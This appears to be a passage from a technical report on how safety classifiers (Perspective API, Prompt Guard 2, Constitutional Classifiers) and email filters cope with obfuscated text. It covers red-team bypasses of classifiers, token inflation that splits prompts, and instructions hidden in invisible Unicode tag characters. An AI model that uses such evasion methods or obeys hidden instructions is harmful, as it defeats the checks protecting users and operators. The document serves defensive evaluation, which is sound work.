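| Model | English | Japanese | Hindi in Latin letters | Average, 12 languages |
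|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT model trained on comments | 0.982 | 0.649 | 0.832 | 0.840 |
| mT5, a general multilingual model | 0.973 | 0.887 | 0.967 | 0.906 |
| Byte-level model, as deployed | 0.977 | 0.896 | 0.968 | 0.919 |

The byte-level model did much better than the BERT model on average, though it gained little in Indonesian and Portuguese and did slightly worse in English. But mT5, which is about the same size and uses word pieces like BERT, achieved most of the same gain, so reading bytes can explain only a small part of the improvement. Both models scored well on romanized Hindi, probably because the labelled training data included it.

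Lees and colleagues also tested English comments, both toxic and harmless, in which they had replaced up to half of the letters with symbols that people can still read. No model had trained on these alterations, and every model did worse as the share of altered letters rose, but the byte-level model did best at every level. A smaller version of it recovered fully after training on comments with 30% of the letters altered, reaching an AUROC of 0.860, the same as on ordinary text. A small mT5 model given the same training stayed 0.021 below its original score.

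AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these results can't show how many harmless comments a website would wrongly remove. Wrongful removals would probably affect some groups of users more than others. When harmless sentences contained the Korean or Japanese word for "homosexual", the smaller version scored them lower than toxic sentences without the word at most half the time, which is no better than guessing.

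Jigsaw will keep Perspective API running until 31 December 2026, then close it, and won't help customers move to another service, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The company attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

### Prompt Guard 2

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or website that an assistant reads. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* recommends it over the first version and describes two sizes. Meta trained the 86-million-parameter model on attacks in English and other languages. The 22-million-parameter model is better suited to English and stops slightly fewer attacks, but Meta says it cuts delay and computing costs by 75%.

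Meta made the tokenization harder to disrupt, expanded the training data, and adjusted the training objective to reduce false positives on unfamiliar data. The new objective could help people who write in unusual ways, because their harmless messages are likely to look unfamiliar. Because Meta made these changes together, comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the tokenization change.

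Altered writing can also reduce how much text the classifier processes at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* has a limit of 512 tokens, and Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning them in parallel. In the tests of AI-text detectors, look-alike characters multiplied the number of tokens by 4.1 for DeBERTa, the model family Prompt Guard comes from. At that rate, a 300-token prompt would grow to about 1,230 tokens and need three segments instead of one. The new tokenization may reduce this growth, but a deployer should check, because splitting a prompt can separate a request from the words that make it harmful. Meta's developer site still documents Prompt Guard 2 alongside newer models such as Muse Spark 1.2.

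### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers depend heavily on training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) generated synthetic training examples from a constitution, a written description of harmful and permitted content. They augmented these examples and added large collections of harmless requests and replies to make the classifiers robust without too many false positives. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the reply as the assistant generated it.

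According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, this system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use. Testers also found ways to bypass it, partly because the second classifier checked replies without the requests that prompted them.

The successor, which Anthropic calls an exchange classifier, judges the reply together with the request. The production version works in two stages. First, a linear probe scores every exchange using internal activations that the assistant computes anyway. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also judges the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage.

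In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which a new system runs alongside the existing one so that it can be measured. It also paid people to attack each design with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

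| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% must have causes other than the new design, perhaps different training data or thresholds, because Anthropic's later version of the old design, in the first row, refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. The reduction in computation is much larger and clearer, at about 97% compared with the old design.

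The vulnerability rates are based on few events. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the old design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final design. If the final design had been no safer than the old one, testers would have found about 3.7 on average, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The result is encouraging, but it can't establish how much safer the final design is.

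A low overall refusal rate could also hide problems in smaller languages, as in the example of stripping accents from Vietnamese. The main text of *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not report refusal rates by language or form of writing, or describe any Unicode normalization.

The design may still help with altered text. A separate classifier can misclassify a message that the assistant interprets correctly, but the probe draws on the assistant's own processing of the message. If that processing captures the meaning of a strangely spelled word, the probe may be able to detect it. An exchange classifier can also catch a harmful answer in ordinary writing, even if it failed to interpret the request. Anthropic didn't test either possibility separately, so its results don't show how much each one helps. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

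### Cloud providers on hidden instructions

The usual problem with invisible characters is that they make words harder for software to recognize, as in the phishing emails. They can also encode instructions that the software can read but the user can't see. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* warns developers about this use of tag characters, which Unicode originally introduced to mark the language of a text.

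Microsoft advises removing invisible characters from an email before an AI assistant receives it. If only the classifier's copy were cleaned, the assistant would still receive any instructions hidden in them. Tag characters are therefore an exception to the rule that an assistant should get the user's text with no normalization stronger than NFC. They have almost no legitimate use outside the three regional flags, so removing them has little effect on users.

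Microsoft's advice also covers zero-width characters in general. For joiners, applying the context rules is safer than removing them all, because an assistant may have to summarize email in Persian or Sinhala, which use joiners.

trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that NFKC leaves Unicode tag characters in place, so the filter has to delete them explicitly. It adds that software that stores text as 16-bit units, as AWS's Java example does, may need several passes. Java stores each tag character in two halves, and deleting one character can bring the halves of another together, so the filter should repeat the deletion until the text stops changing.

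trackr.live also recommends looking for tag characters before any normalization, since a normalizer that deletes them also deletes the evidence. This is compatible with Microsoft's advice if the software counts the characters first, then removes them, and only then searches for keywords. To protect privacy, it can log the number of tags, their positions and a hash of the text instead of storing every message in full.

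### What the operators disclose

The table compares the systems by what their operators have published about altered text.

| System | Normalization described | Training described | What the figures can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail with RETVec | Optional lowercasing | Word vectors trained on typos | The new encoder caught more spam |
| Microsoft's email protection | Character recognition from images, and advice to strip invisible characters | Spam classifiers, without details | Several layers together caught nearly all of one campaign |
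| Perspective API | None | Byte-level model trained on comments | Reading bytes helped somewhat with altered English |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Changes to tokenization | More data and a new objective | The smaller model costs much less to run |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | None in the main text | Synthetic examples | The final design costs far less than the old one |

None of these figures isolates the effect of a normalizer. Google came closest to a controlled test on production data, but it compared two encoders. Jigsaw tested altered text directly, but only English comments that its researchers had altered with a program. Microsoft observed real attackers, but it could not turn off its other layers to measure the text filters alone.

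The operators also say little about harmless messages in unusual writing. Microsoft's trouble with the three flags is the only concrete example of a false alarm caused by a legitimate invisible character, and Microsoft doesn't say how often such false alarms occur. Google's 19.4% reduction covers all legitimate email, most of which presumably contains no deliberate alterations.

Operators have good reasons to keep their exact rules secret, because attackers would use them. But operators could repeat ActiveCampaign's test on a larger scale without revealing any rules. They would alter harmless and harmful messages in each language and publish how often the verdict changed in each direction.
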